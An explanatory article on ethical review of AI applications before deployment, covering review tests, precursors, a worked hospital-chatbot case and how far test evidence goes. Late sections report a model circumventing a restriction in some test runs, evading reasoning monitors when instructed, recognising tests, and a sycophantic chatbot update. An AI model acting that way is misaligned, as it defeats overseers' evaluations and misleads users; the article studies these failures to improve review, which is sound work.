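# Ethical review of AI applications before deployment

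## What is an ethical review of an AI application?

An ethical review of an AI application is a structured examination of whether a specific AI system is morally acceptable for a specific use. It takes place before deployment, the point at which the application starts to affect people outside a test, and ends in a decision or a recommendation. The person, committee or office that carries it out is the review body. Companies, government agencies, universities and hospitals run such reviews under many names, and their review bodies have very different powers.

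The review consists of two tests. In the outcome test, reviewers ask whether anyone understands what the application will do. An outcome is any effect on people or society, intended or not, including effects on people who never use the system. For example, a hiring tool affects the applicants it screens out as well as the recruiter who bought it. In the norm test, reviewers ask whether those outcomes are compatible with widely shared moral norms, which are rules or values that most cultures and moral outlooks accept, such as the rule against harming innocent people.

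### How an application can pass one test and fail the other

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) mentions a perfectly unbiased face recognition system that an authoritarian state uses to track down dissidents. Everyone involved knows the system will find them, and further testing would only confirm that it does so reliably. It therefore passes the outcome test, but it still fails the norm test.

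The same paper gives an example of the opposite failure, in which an application passes the norm test on its stated purpose but fails the outcome test. Researchers build a system to help students stay in education, an aim hardly anyone would object to. Because the system learns by trial and reward, it may learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk of leaving. Nobody knows whether it does this until someone checks.

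That pass is provisional, because reviewers can only judge outcomes that someone has described to them. If a trial showed that the system neglected the weakest students, they would have to run the norm test again with the new facts. But a reviewer who already knows of one gravely wrong outcome can refuse the application without tracing all the others.

### Why the application is the unit of review

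A face-matching model measures how similar two face images are. On a phone, it compares the person holding it with a stored record of the owner, who set up the feature and can switch it off. Connected to a camera on a police van, the same model can compare everyone who walks past with a list of wanted people. The computation is almost the same, but the passers-by never agreed to take part, and a match may lead to an arrest.

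The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, separates these uses. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page describes remote biometric identification systems as typically perceiving several people at once without their active involvement. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, for instance to unlock a device. A commentary quoted in Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally* adds that searching a crowd for one person still involves scanning everyone in it.

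Even two uses of live facial recognition to search crowds can have different results. London's Metropolitan Police credits the technology with more than 2,100 arrests, and its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year when more than three million faces passed its cameras. When the British Transport Police tried it at busy London railway stations, more than 330,000 scans produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is a false alert rate of about 0.0003%, the same as the rate given for the Metropolitan Police in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (October 2025). A rate based on a single error is imprecise, but on this measure the technology did no worse in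 the stations than on the streets. However, only the Metropolitan Police had arrests to weigh against the intrusion. A review of live facial recognition in general would have missed this difference. Reviewers of the station pilot would have had to ask how many wanted people were likely to pass those particular cameras.

An AI application is an AI system put to a stated use by stated users, with effects on identifiable people. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a framework for public agencies, that a system includes not only its software but also the data, the history of discrimination in the setting and the people who act on the output. To assess a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, for example, reviewers need to know how the algorithm calculates its scores and how police officers and judges influence its inputs and interpret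 the scores.

Deciding which systems need review takes some judgement. Reisman and colleagues would exempt a spell-checker that an official uses on meeting notes, but would not let an agency define its systems so narrowly that it excluded software for assigning school places. They also warn against covering only systems that profile individuals, since some predictive policing tools rate neighbourhoods and can still burden some communities more than others.

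Reviewing a particular application makes general principles usable. In *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) found that European frameworks for trustworthy AI often appear too wide and complex for evaluating a single application, so they wrote a two-page checklist for doing so. This approach is harder to use with general-purpose models, which people can use in many ways that the maker did not choose.

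### Origins in research ethics and environmental assessment

One precursor of the AI review is the research ethics committee, which approves or refuses research on human participants and is called an institutional review board in the United States. The American system was shaped in large part by scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. In response to such abuses, the Belmont Report of 1979 set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The Common Rule, a federal regulation, sets procedures for applying them.

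The Common Rule, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a review board to find that a study minimises the risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. The board must also check that the selection of participants is equitable and that researchers will seek informed consent, unless an exception applies. When the full board votes, at least one member whose main concerns are outside science must be present.

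Under the regulation, the board also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. For AI this is a large omission. Bernstein and colleagues report that many boards decline to review a project that studies an algorithm and involves no human subjects. Where a project does have participants, the board may still consider only risks in the laboratory. David Magnus, a co-founder of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, a panel that examines research proposals for harm to society, gives an example in Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. A team developing wearable robotic devices had dealt very well with the risks to its participants but had not considered the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore the devices in ordinary life.

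*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a set of recommendations from SACHRP, the US health department's advisory committee on research participants, urges boards to identify and seek to minimise risks to living people whom the research exposes to harm, even if they are not its subjects. That would cover a pedestrian who crosses the path of an experimental delivery robot, but not obviously the people who lose work to the finished product five years later.

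Environmental impact assessment, the other ancestor, starts from those wider effects. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report the findings in an environmental impact statement. Reisman and colleagues modelled an algorithmic impact assessment on this process. An impact assessment is a written account, made before deployment, of expected effects, affected people and safeguards. Ethical reviewers base their judgement on this account, but an organisation can produce one without holding a review.

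Under the 2018 proposal, a public agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system and disclose each system it has or plans to acquire. It would then assess the likely harms and plan how outside researchers could examine the system in use. The public could comment on all of this while the agency could still negotiate or refuse a contract. The requirement would apply however the agency acquired the system. That clause responded to a case in New Orleans, where the data company Palantir gave the police its analytics platform free of charge. The gift made the arrangement less visible to the city council, and the city let the contract lapse after journalists exposed it.

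Reisman and colleagues concede that environmental statements, their model, have not solved environmental degradation, though the process has a reputation for making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and the public better informed. The idea still spread quickly, and by 2021, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, the Canadian government required its agencies that use algorithms to complete a checklist version.

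### How ethical review differs from compliance, testing and audit

Organisations often run an ethical review alongside other checks, and sometimes under the same name.

| Activity | Main question | Usual timing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical review | Do we understand the outcomes, and are they morally acceptable? | Before deployment | A decision or recommendation |
| Legal compliance check | Does the application break a law in force? | Before deployment and during use | A legal opinion or certificate |
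| Technical safety testing | How well does the system perform, and how does it fail? | During development and after changes | Measurements |
| Audit | What is the application doing in practice? | After deployment | Findings about its actual effects |

A lawful application can still be morally doubtful. When a court ruled for the Metropolitan Police over live facial recognition, its commissioner said the judgment confirmed that the force "is right - and acting lawfully". A finding of lawfulness doesn't establish that the force is right. Big Brother Watch (2025) had objected that scanning more than three million people in a year risks making London feel like an open prison. Reviewers might reject that objection, but they would have to answer it on its merits. Ethical review still overlaps considerably with law, since rules on privacy and discrimination put moral norms into statute. Committees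 working under the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) must check both a project's compliance with data protection rules and the fairness and transparency of its algorithms.

Technical testing provides much of the evidence for the outcome test. The BBC reported that eight out of ten false alerts in the London deployments involved Black people, and that the police considered the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. A larger test could show whether the system makes more mistakes with Black faces. Testing can't settle how large a disparity the public should tolerate in exchange for arrests, because that is a moral question.

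Audits examine what has already happened. Bernstein and colleagues cite one in which researchers found that gender recognition software was especially inaccurate for women with dark skin. Such an audit can catch problems that a review before deployment missed. Aucouturier and Grinbaum call review before the event "often inadequate" for AI projects, because many ethical issues only become apparent during development and use. They want ethics committees to stay in touch with a project after approving it. Reisman and colleagues suggest repeating the assessment every two years or so. Repeated reviews begin to merge with audits, since a reviewer renewing an approval will want to see the record of the application in use.

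### The possible verdicts, and who is bound by them

A review body can approve an application, approve it with conditions, return it for changes or refuse it. Article 16 of the Chinese measures of 2023 lists the same four options and requires two-thirds of the members present to support a decision. An application approved with conditions may go ahead without another review once its makers have met them, while one returned for changes must be reviewed again. Some systems do not make this distinction. Under the Common Rule, reviewers have a single power to require modifications, and the AI-specific measures that China issued in April 2026 list only approval, approval after modification and disapproval, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

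The conditions a review body sets usually aim to reduce residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The body might restrict who can use the application or require staged deployment, in which a small group gets the application first and it is released more widely only if the observed outcomes are acceptable.

Rejecting a project tends to require more procedure than approving it. An American board that rejects a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. Under the expedited procedure for low-risk studies, a single experienced reviewer can approve a project, but only the full board can reject it. Bernstein and colleagues describe rejection as rare at institutional review boards and at Stanford's panel, so the number of rejections is a poor measure of how much a review body changes projects. American boards and Chinese committees may also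 suspend or terminate projects they have already approved.

How much a verdict matters depends on whether the body decides or advises. An institutional review board decides, and university or hospital officials may not approve a study unless the board has, though they may turn down one that it has approved. An advisory body leaves the choice to someone else, such as a minister or a head of product, and its influence depends on whether that person has to wait for the advice or respond to it. Stanford's panel only sends a recommendation to the grant programme, but the programme withholds the money until the researchers have completed the process, so they have a strong reason to take the panel's comments seriously.

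Reisman and colleagues left the initial assessment to the agency that wants the system. They recognized that officials might treat it as a formality, so they proposed that members of the public be able to challenge a deficient assessment before an oversight body or in court, and stop the system from going into use.

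## What should the review examine?

The outcome test and the norm test both break down into smaller questions. Published question sets differ in length and wording, but the ten questions below cover most of their content. Asking them in order saves work, because reviewers don't need to test the software if its purpose is unacceptable or a printed leaflet would be enough.

| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
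|---|---|
| 1. What is the purpose, and is it legitimate? | Business case, budget, the results the team will count as success |
| 2. Is AI needed at all? | A comparison with simpler options, including no change |
| 3. Does the system do what its makers claim? | Tests on realistic cases, under the conditions of actual use |
| 4. Whom does it affect, including people who never use it? | Records of the people served, interviews, consultation with staff |
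| 5. What harms could follow, how bad are they, and who bears them? | Incident records, expert judgement, error rates for each group |
| 6. How might people misuse it? | Attempts to break it, contract terms on the reuse of data |
| 7. Who can step in, and how fast? | Staff rotas, response times, rehearsals |
| 8. Can people get an explanation and challenge the result? | The wording they will see, a complaints procedure with deadlines |
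| 9. Who answers for failure? | A named owner, liability clauses, insurance |
| 10. When and how would the organisation withdraw it? | Agreed stopping points, a fallback that works |

An invented case shows how to apply the questions. A city hospital sends about 1,000 patients home after surgery each month. It wants to offer them a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, wounds and activity at any hour for 30 days after discharge. The chatbot combines a general-purpose language model from an outside supplier with the hospital's leaflets and each patient's discharge summary. At present, patients can ring a nurse on weekdays from nine to five, and a third of calls go unanswered. The project team has sent a twelve-page file to the hospital's review body.

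### Purpose and need

Reviewers start with the system's purpose because they judge every later answer against it. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire mainly for officials who buy AI systems, opens with the system's aim and the problem it should solve. UNESCO rules out social scoring (rating people on their general conduct) and mass surveillance. It also asks whether someone else could adapt the system for either use.

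The hospital team says the chatbot's purpose is "faster answers for patients". The reviewer asks for the business case and finds that the team expects to save two nursing posts by closing the phone line. Saving money is a legitimate aim for a hospital, but it changes the proposal, because the chatbot would replace the nurses on the phone instead of adding to them. The team hasn't explained whom patients could call if the chatbot couldn't help.

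The review should ask whether the project needs AI, since a good purpose doesn't justify every means of pursuing it. UNESCO asks buyers whether they have considered options without an algorithm and computationally simpler kinds of AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, has a set of "zero questions" on whether to build or deploy a system at all. Among other things, a team considers whether existing tools and processes would solve the problem better, how much risk AI would add to the present arrangement, and what benefits people would lose without the project. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026), an audit method for AI projects, includes a test of "public justification", which requires the team to argue openly why it uses AI, how this serves the public interest and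 why it is better than the alternatives.

The hospital team compared the chatbot only with the existing phone line, which is easy to improve on. The reviewer asks for the call log and finds that 360 of the 600 calls nurses answered last month concerned the same twenty subjects, such as when to shower or change a dressing. A web page with twenty answers written by clinicians could handle those calls without the risk of inventing a dose. The other 240 calls depended on the patient's own operation and medicines. A chatbot is easier to justify for these, but so are longer nursing hours, and the team has not estimated the cost of either the web page or the extra hours.

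### Performance, people and harm

A performance claim needs evidence from the conditions of actual use. The team reports that two surgeons judged 188 of 200 test answers (94%) acceptable. The reviewer asks to see the other 12. In three, the chatbot told a patient with signs of an emergency, such as a blood clot, to rest and wait. Only 20 of the test questions described an emergency, so the chatbot missed 15% of the cases that mattered most. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

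An average can easily hide this kind of failure. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment list by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, warns that accuracy may not be the right measure and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives as well. The hospital's test is also weak because staff wrote the questions in tidy English, while patients will type in pain, misspell drug names and leave out the symptom that matters. The reviewer asks for a new test that takes its questions from the call log and includes many more emergencies.

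Next the reviewer checks who is missing from the file, because nobody will look for harm to people whom the team has not identified. The team lists patients and nurses. UNESCO asks which groups most need the tool and which have the least power to influence its development. With those questions in mind, the reviewer adds:

- relatives who type on a patient's behalf
- emergency department staff, who will see everyone the chatbot sends in
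- patients who have no smartphone or read little English.

Patients without a smartphone may never use the chatbot, yet they could lose the most if the phone line closes. The nurses' entry also needs more detail, because the expert group asks whether a system could de-skill the workforce, and nurses who stop taking calls may get worse at spotting trouble over the phone. The team consulted five patients but recruited them all through the hospital's app, so it hasn't heard from anyone an app would exclude.

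The Council of Europe separately rates a harm's scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it reaches and for how long), reversibility and probability. UNESCO uses nearly the same headings, with gravity running from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic". Separate ratings show differences that a single score can hide. A missed blood clot may kill one person, while needless trips to the emergency department may take up an afternoon for hundreds of people. The Council of Europe wants teams to consider both grave harm to a few people and lesser harm to many.

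Whether a harm can be reversed affects which safeguards are worth having. The Council of Europe ranks four responses to harm: avoiding it, reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position and, last, compensating them. The hospital can apologise for a needless trip and refund the fare. For missed emergencies, only the first two responses are of much use, because the hospital can't restore a patient who has died.

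If ten patients a month described an emergency to the chatbot, a 15% miss rate would mean it wrongly reassured one or two of them. But patients who seek help at two o'clock on a Sunday morning currently reach nobody, and the team has no figures on how many of them wait too long as a result. Without that baseline, the reviewer can't tell whether the chatbot would increase or reduce harm.

The team has not broken its results down by age or language either. If 30 of the 1,000 patients misunderstood the chatbot's advice, the overall rate would be 3%. But if all 30 were among 100 patients who read little English, the rate in that group would be 30%. The Council of Europe calls this proportion the group's level of exposure and asks teams to estimate it separately.

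### Misuse and human control

Misuse includes ordinary people using a system in ways its makers did not intend, as well as attacks by outsiders. To address it, the hospital team shows a notice on the screen that the chatbot is not for emergencies, but a frightened patient will probably ignore this if nothing else is open. The reviewer treats this as a foreseeable use and asks the team to design for it instead of warning against it. Someone who picks up a patient's phone might also read the discharge summary, or a patient might persuade the chatbot to approve a higher dose of painkillers.

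Organisations can misuse their own systems too. The Council of Europe asks whether someone could repurpose a system in ways that raise new concerns. At the hospital, the stored conversations are the most likely thing to be repurposed. An analyst could use them to predict who will stop taking their medicine or miss an appointment, and the supplier might want them to train its next model. The team has set no contract terms on who may reuse them.

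The question about human control often gets a vague answer, so the expert group's three definitions are useful. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether and when to use it.

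The hospital team promises "human oversight", meaning that a nurse will read 50 conversations a week. This puts a human on the loop. The nurse might notice a recurring error, but would read Saturday night's conversation too late to help the patient. Having a nurse approve every answer would solve this, but the service could then run round the clock only with night staff. As a compromise, the reviewer suggests that the chatbot hand over to a person whenever a patient mentions certain symptoms. The reviewer also asks who would take over at three in the morning, and the team says it has nobody on the rota then.

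The handover also raises a confidentiality problem. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training exercise in which a chatbot user admits to panicking but wants the conversation kept private. Trainees discuss whether the chatbot should alert someone else, and whether it should then tell the user. Similarly, a discharged patient might tell the hospital's chatbot that they have stopped taking a heart drug and ask it not to tell the doctor. The hospital should decide before deployment how the chatbot will handle such requests, and should tell patients what it has decided.

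### Appeal, responsibility and withdrawal

A patient who followed bad advice from the chatbot will want to know where it came from and have somebody put it right. The hospital team, however, sees no need for an appeals process, because the chatbot only gives advice. UNESCO asks how people learn that they can request an explanation, and how long an organisation takes to review a complaint and to correct a decision. The reviewer proposes that each answer link to the leaflet passage behind it and that the hospital reply to complaints within a fixed time. The team also needs to decide whether conversations go into the medical record. If they don't, the doctor who sees the patient the following week won't know what the chatbot advised.

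On responsibility, UNESCO asks who has ultimate decision-making authority in the project and how the organisation allocates liability. The hospital team says "the project board" has authority and assumes that the supplier would pay for wrong answers. Each board member can assume that another is watching, so the reviewer asks for one named clinician with the power to switch the chatbot off. The reviewer also requests the contract and finds that it caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, so they ask for written confirmation from the hospital's insurer that its policy covers the chatbot's advice.

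The review should examine whether the organisation could switch the system off in practice, which can be harder than it sounds. The expert group asks whether a team has a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely, and whether it has tested its fallback plans. UNESCO also asks for the extreme cases that would warrant an immediate stop, and the monitoring plan in the Council of Europe's method runs until the organisation retires the system. The hospital's IT department can disable the chatbot within five minutes. But managers would hesitate to do so once the phone nurses have moved to other wards, because recent patients would have nobody to ask.

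The reviewer therefore asks the team to keep the phone line open for the first six months and to write down what would lead them to withdraw the chatbot. One trigger might be a single confirmed case in which it told a patient with emergency symptoms to wait. The team should also decide what would happen to the stored conversations after a withdrawal.

By this point the reviewer has well over a dozen requests, and a team that receives them all at once may start with the easiest. When Prégent and Grinbaum tried out their training materials, participants acting as reviewers sometimes marked dozens of issues or measures as urgent, so the exercises allow them at most eight measures. Lawyers among the participants went quickly to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness. For the chatbot, the most urgent requests are the new emergency test, the night-time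 handover and a decision on the phone line, because each affects whether a patient in danger gets help in time.

### Which question sets ask whether the system should exist

Governments have their own question sets, such as China's six review headings and Canada's questionnaire. The table compares five sets that organisations elsewhere can also adopt. The five sets differ most on the questions that could stop a project.

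| Question set | Is the purpose legitimate? | Is AI needed? | Is the harm reversible? | Can people appeal? | When should the system stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Rules out social scoring and mass surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes, with deadlines | Cases for an immediate stop |
| Council of Europe | Compatibility with human rights | Yes | Yes | Access to remedies | Review until retirement |
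| High-Level Expert Group on AI | No question | No question | No question | Means of redress | Stop button, fallback plans |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Heading on purpose | No heading | No heading | No heading | Heading on monitoring |
| Prégent and Grinbaum | Only whether the AI's role is clear | No question | No question | No question | No question |

UNESCO and the Council of Europe ask most directly whether the system should exist. In UNESCO's questionnaire, questions on proportionality come before the detailed assessment. The questionnaire implements the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which offers societies a basis for accepting or rejecting AI technologies. Under the Council of Europe's method, a team decides early on whether to proceed. It can drop the project because the risks outweigh the benefits, or because the use is incompatible with human rights however large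 the benefits are. The team can revisit the decision after planning its safeguards, when it knows more about the residual risk.

The expert group's list is mainly about how to build a system well. It covers some matters in useful detail, including over-reliance, emotional attachment to a chatbot and access for people with disabilities. Its definition of human-in-command comes closest to addressing whether a system should exist, because it includes the decision not to use AI in a particular situation. The group also raises necessity, but only for the processing of personal data. The hospital team could answer every question on the list carefully without considering a web page with twenty answers as an alternative.

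ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is an international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Its headings include intended and unintended uses, benefits and harms, reasonably foreseeable misuse and an approval process. Another heading, on thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, gives organisations that follow the standard a place to set limits. The standard has no heading devoted to alternatives to AI.

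Prégent and Grinbaum's checklist for reviewers of research projects has six questions on context and 21 others, three for each of the expert group's seven requirements. They wrote it to help people spot issues and deliberately left it incomplete. In their exercises, participants look for practicable changes to a project, but may recommend abandoning it if they explain why no measure would be enough. Requiring that explanation is sensible, because beginners in their sessions tended to jump from "this system might be biased" to "nobody should build it" without considering less drastic measures. However, nothing in the checklist prompts reviewers to ask whether a project needs AI.

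Some of the difference comes from the intended readers. UNESCO has reason to ask about alternatives because an official who has not yet signed a contract can still choose one, whereas a company assessing its own product has usually already spent money on it.

A longer list of questions would not be enough to fix this, because a team can give an uninformative answer even to a good question. Critics worry that checklists encourage box-ticking, and the hospital's file is an example. Asked whether a human oversees the chatbot, the team could truthfully tick "yes" based on a review of 50 conversations a week. The reviewer found the problem only by asking who would be awake at three in the morning.

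## When are an application's outcomes understood well enough?

Suppose the hospital team returns three months later, having tested the chatbot on 3,000 questions based on the call log, 300 of which describe emergencies. Clinicians checked every answer and found none dangerous. The team says it now understands what the chatbot will do. Before agreeing, the reviewer needs to know what kind of understanding the team has.

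### Frequency, cause and limits

Understanding a system can mean knowing how often each outcome occurs, why it occurs, or where the system stops behaving as it did in tests. The hospital team has evidence about frequency but knows little about causes. If the chatbot gave a wrong dose, the team couldn't say whether the leaflet was ambiguous, the discharge summary listed one drug under two names, or the language model made the number up. The team hasn't looked for limits, since every test question was in English and concerned an operation the hospital performs often.

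Reviewers need to know how often each outcome occurs to compare harm with benefit. Knowing the cause of a fault lets engineers repair it and predict which other cases share it, while knowing a medical chatbot's limits lets a hospital identify which patients should not use it. A review body can often approve an application without knowing causes, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. It is harder to approve one without knowing its limits, because a measured failure rate applies only to conditions like those of the test.

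### What a large trial found about breast screening

Few AI applications have better evidence on how often their outcomes occur than the breast-screening software that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

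The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a rise of up to 20%. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support is not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

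Other results were clearer. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. A health service could reasonably act on these figures.

The trial is less informative about causes, because women in the AI group got both the sorting and the help with detection, and comparing the two groups can't separate their effects. The findings also come from one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1, which gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. In the Swedish trial the highest score sent a mammogram to a second radiologist, so a clinic that installed the new version would change who gets a second reader. It would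 need to ask whether its approval still held, even if the new version looks like an improvement.

### Why full understanding is out of reach

More testing would narrow these gaps but not close them. David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects on society. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often so entrenched that changing it is hard. The hospital, for example, could easily close the chatbot in its first month. After two years it would have enough records to judge the chatbot properly, but closing it would be much harder because the phone nurses would be gone.

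The usual response is to try harder to foresee the effects. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) calls this laudable but limited, because surprises remain likely however careful the forecast. Forecasting can also draw attention to thrilling scenarios. His example is "grey goo", a swarm of self-replicating nanorobots that consumes all matter on the planet. The scenario distracted people from more pressing questions about nanotechnology, and Eric Drexler, who devised it, conceded that it was not very likely.

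An application can produce unexpected outcomes because working conditions differ from test conditions. Google's mammography AI caught 54.1% of cancers in a test on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. Researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting its output affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new data differed enough that the system's threshold needed resetting, which the test on past mammograms had not revealed.

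Users also change how they use an application. Patients who find the chatbot helpful with wound care may start asking it about chest pain or loneliness. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* points out that a technology can also affect people's lives outside the uses it was designed for. Surgeons who know the chatbot exists may explain less at discharge, so that patients start using it knowing less than those in the pilot did.

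The hardest changes to predict come from feedback, when a system's output alters the data that people later use to judge or improve it. If the chatbot wrongly told patients to stay at home, fewer of them would come in, and the hospital would record fewer complications after surgery. Engineers who used those records to update the chatbot would train it to treat complications as rare.

### How much a clean test record proves

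The hospital's clean record does put a ceiling on how often the chatbot can fail, at least under certain assumptions. If it fails on a share *p* of questions, the chance that it gets through *n* independent questions without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The conventional upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

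The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The result is a 95% upper bound, so the true rate could be anywhere below it, including zero.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the hospital's patients ask 3,000 questions a month, they might get up to three dangerous answers a month. If the supplier sold the chatbot across the country and it answered 500,000 questions a day, it might give up to 500 dangerous answers a day. The same test record may therefore be good enough for one hospital but far too weak for a national service.

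The bound for emergencies is higher, at 1 in 100, because only 300 of the test questions described one. At ten emergencies a month, the chatbot could miss about one a year. Still, a perfect score on the original 20 emergency questions would have left a possible miss rate of 14%. Even one failure in 3,000 tests would raise the bound for those tests from 1 to about 1.6 per 1,000.

This depends on the tests being independent and representative. If the team had written 300 questions and rephrased each one ten times, the 3,000 results would provide little more evidence than 300, since a chatbot that can answer one wording can usually answer the next. Tests can be unrepresentative because they are too easy, like the tidy questions that hospital staff wrote for the first trial, or because they are too hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, includes a test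 in which a restriction blocks the model's work. The model looked for a way around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for an earlier model. The company warns that failure rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent ordinary use. These rates are useful for comparing models and finding faults, but multiplying them by the number of users would not give a sound estimate of failures in ordinary use.

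Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with the new model, and an automated monitor found no behaviour at its highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. The 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the rate of such behaviour at about 1 in 18,000. But the monitor read the model's written reasoning, and in separate tests the model could sometimes evade such monitors when told to. The bound would double if the monitor missed half of all failures, and there would be no bound on any kind of failure it always missed.

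The last assumption is that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, the new model's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test 9.6% of the time, up from 2.8% for its predecessor. A model that recognises tests may be more careful in them than it is with customers. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, it still found about 57% fewer serious problems with the new one, so the improvement doesn't depend on openly recognised tests. But this check can't catch a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in the model's November successor, so the problem seems to be growing.

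If a model can detect that it is being tested, passing 30,000 tests is no more reassuring than passing 3,000. To get better evidence, developers would have to make the tests harder to distinguish from real work, or watch the model in actual use.

### Which evidence to trust for what

Reviewers rarely have only test results. The table lists common sources of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest for measuring an application's effects.

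| Source | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert foresight | Naming possible harms before the system exists | How often they occur, and surprises |
| Consultation | Uses and harms that only affected people know about | Frequency, and harms people can't notice |
| Laboratory tests | Rare or dangerous cases on demand | How real users behave |
| Pilot | Real users, staff and working conditions | Rare harms, and what would have happened anyway |
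| Randomised trial | Whether the application caused the difference | Slow harms, and outcomes nobody chose to measure |

The order changes if the aim is to discover harms nobody has thought of. A randomised trial measures only the outcomes its designers thought to include. Twenty conversations with discharged patients might reveal that some play down their symptoms for fear of being readmitted, which no trial of the chatbot's accuracy would pick up. Foresight and consultation are therefore worth doing first, even though their estimates of how often harms occur are unreliable, because they determine what later studies measure.

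Reviewers may hope to find ready-made measures for whatever they need to count. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of how well AI systems follow ethical principles, from 257 papers that turned up mainly in a search of computing research up to August 2023. Fairness alone accounts for 46% of them, and together with transparency, privacy and trust it makes up about 90%. More than half of the measures examine the model and 43% its output, whereas only a quarter look at how people interact with that output. (A measure can fall into several of these groups.)

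Rismani and colleagues found no measures for violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking, or for cultural, socio-economic or political harm. The measures they classed under harm to society covered only loss of information, for instance when users can't understand a system, and damage to the environment. A reviewer asking whether the chatbot would put nurses out of work, or whether facial recognition would keep people away from protests, would find no measure there. The search missed unpublished work and could not include later research, so some of these gaps may have narrowed since.

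Even where measures exist, they usually don't measure the harm itself. One counts how often a model completes a sentence with something offensive. This detects a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, but not whether anyone was hurt. Rismani and colleagues found no case in the collection in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Only 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. One of the few concrete rules of thumb is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Without such a criterion, a review body has to decide for itself whether a result is alarming.

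### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, after collecting several of the kinds of evidence in the table. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company ran automated tests, checked for dangerous answers and had experts talk to the model. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product in real use. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

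OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease and released the update on April 24 and 25. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, the company could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

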